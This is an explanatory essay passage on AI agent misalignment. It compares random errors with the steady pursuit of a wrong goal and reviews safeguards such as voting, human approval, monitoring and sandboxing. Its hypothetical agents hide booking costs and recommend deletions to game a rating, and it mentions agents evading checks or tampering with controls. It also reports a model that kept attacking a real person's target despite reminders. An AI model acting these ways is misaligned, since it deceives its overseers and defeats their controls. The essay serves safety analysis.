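An inconsistent agent could still carry out a short harmful plan. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of getting permanently distracted. It would finish a five-step plan 95% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about 0.004% of the time. Deleting a hospital's records might take only the short plan, while taking over a government presumably needs something like the long one. But if there were 100,000 independent attempts at the long plan, about four would be expected to succeed.

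Reliability also improves. If the chance of distraction fell to 0.1% per step, the agent would finish the long plan 37% of the time. The main models in Hägele and colleagues' study came out in the first half of 2025, and developers have strong reasons to make newer ones better at long tasks. One of the researchers replied to this objection that companies work to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. But an agent with a harmful goal can succeed if its total error in carrying out its plan is low enough, and how that error divides makes little difference.

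Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that people should worry if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. Graham and colleagues' reanalysis shows something like this for answers to exam questions. This is weak evidence about goals, since a model can answer chemistry questions consistently without having any goals.

### Safeguards against accidents and against wrong goals

Accidents and the steady pursuit of a wrong goal require different safeguards. If the booking agent occasionally deletes a colleague's calendar by accident while tidying up files, a second attempt would probably go better. Trying again will not help if the agent hides the cost of its bookings every month to get a better rating.

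Repeating a task is a good safeguard against errors that vary between attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Voting works similarly. If an agent wrongly recommends deleting a file on 10% of independent attempts, a majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it recommends the deletion every time because deletions improve its rating, voting will not catch the error.

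Many actions can't be repeated or averaged, because the first attempt has already changed the world. For these, the charity can keep backups, limit the agent's spending, and require a person to approve anything irreversible.

An agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal may look for ways around such checks. Designers have to correct what training rewards, and testers have to give the agent realistic opportunities to misbehave. Supervisors should look for patterns across many actions, since each may seem harmless on its own, and should prevent the agent from tampering with the controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several such measures, including monitoring, reviews of code changes and *sandboxing*, which confines an agent to an isolated environment and also limits the damage from accidents.

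*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes matching the remedy to the cause. If a model has lost track of a warning during a long task, repeating the warning just before the decision should help. If it never looked for the danger, it needs a chance to investigate and training in when to do so. If it understood the danger and acted anyway, its values need correcting. The essay predicts that the last cause is the rarest, but presents no experiments. The follow-up tests of Mythos 5 are a worrying counterexample, because the model kept attacking after researchers added many reminders that its target was a real person.

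In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They called their review relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

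If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet very capable, it could rise as they improve, even if their goals stay the same. Any safety that comes from models losing track of what they are doing in long tasks could also shrink, because developers are trying to fix that fault to make the models more useful.
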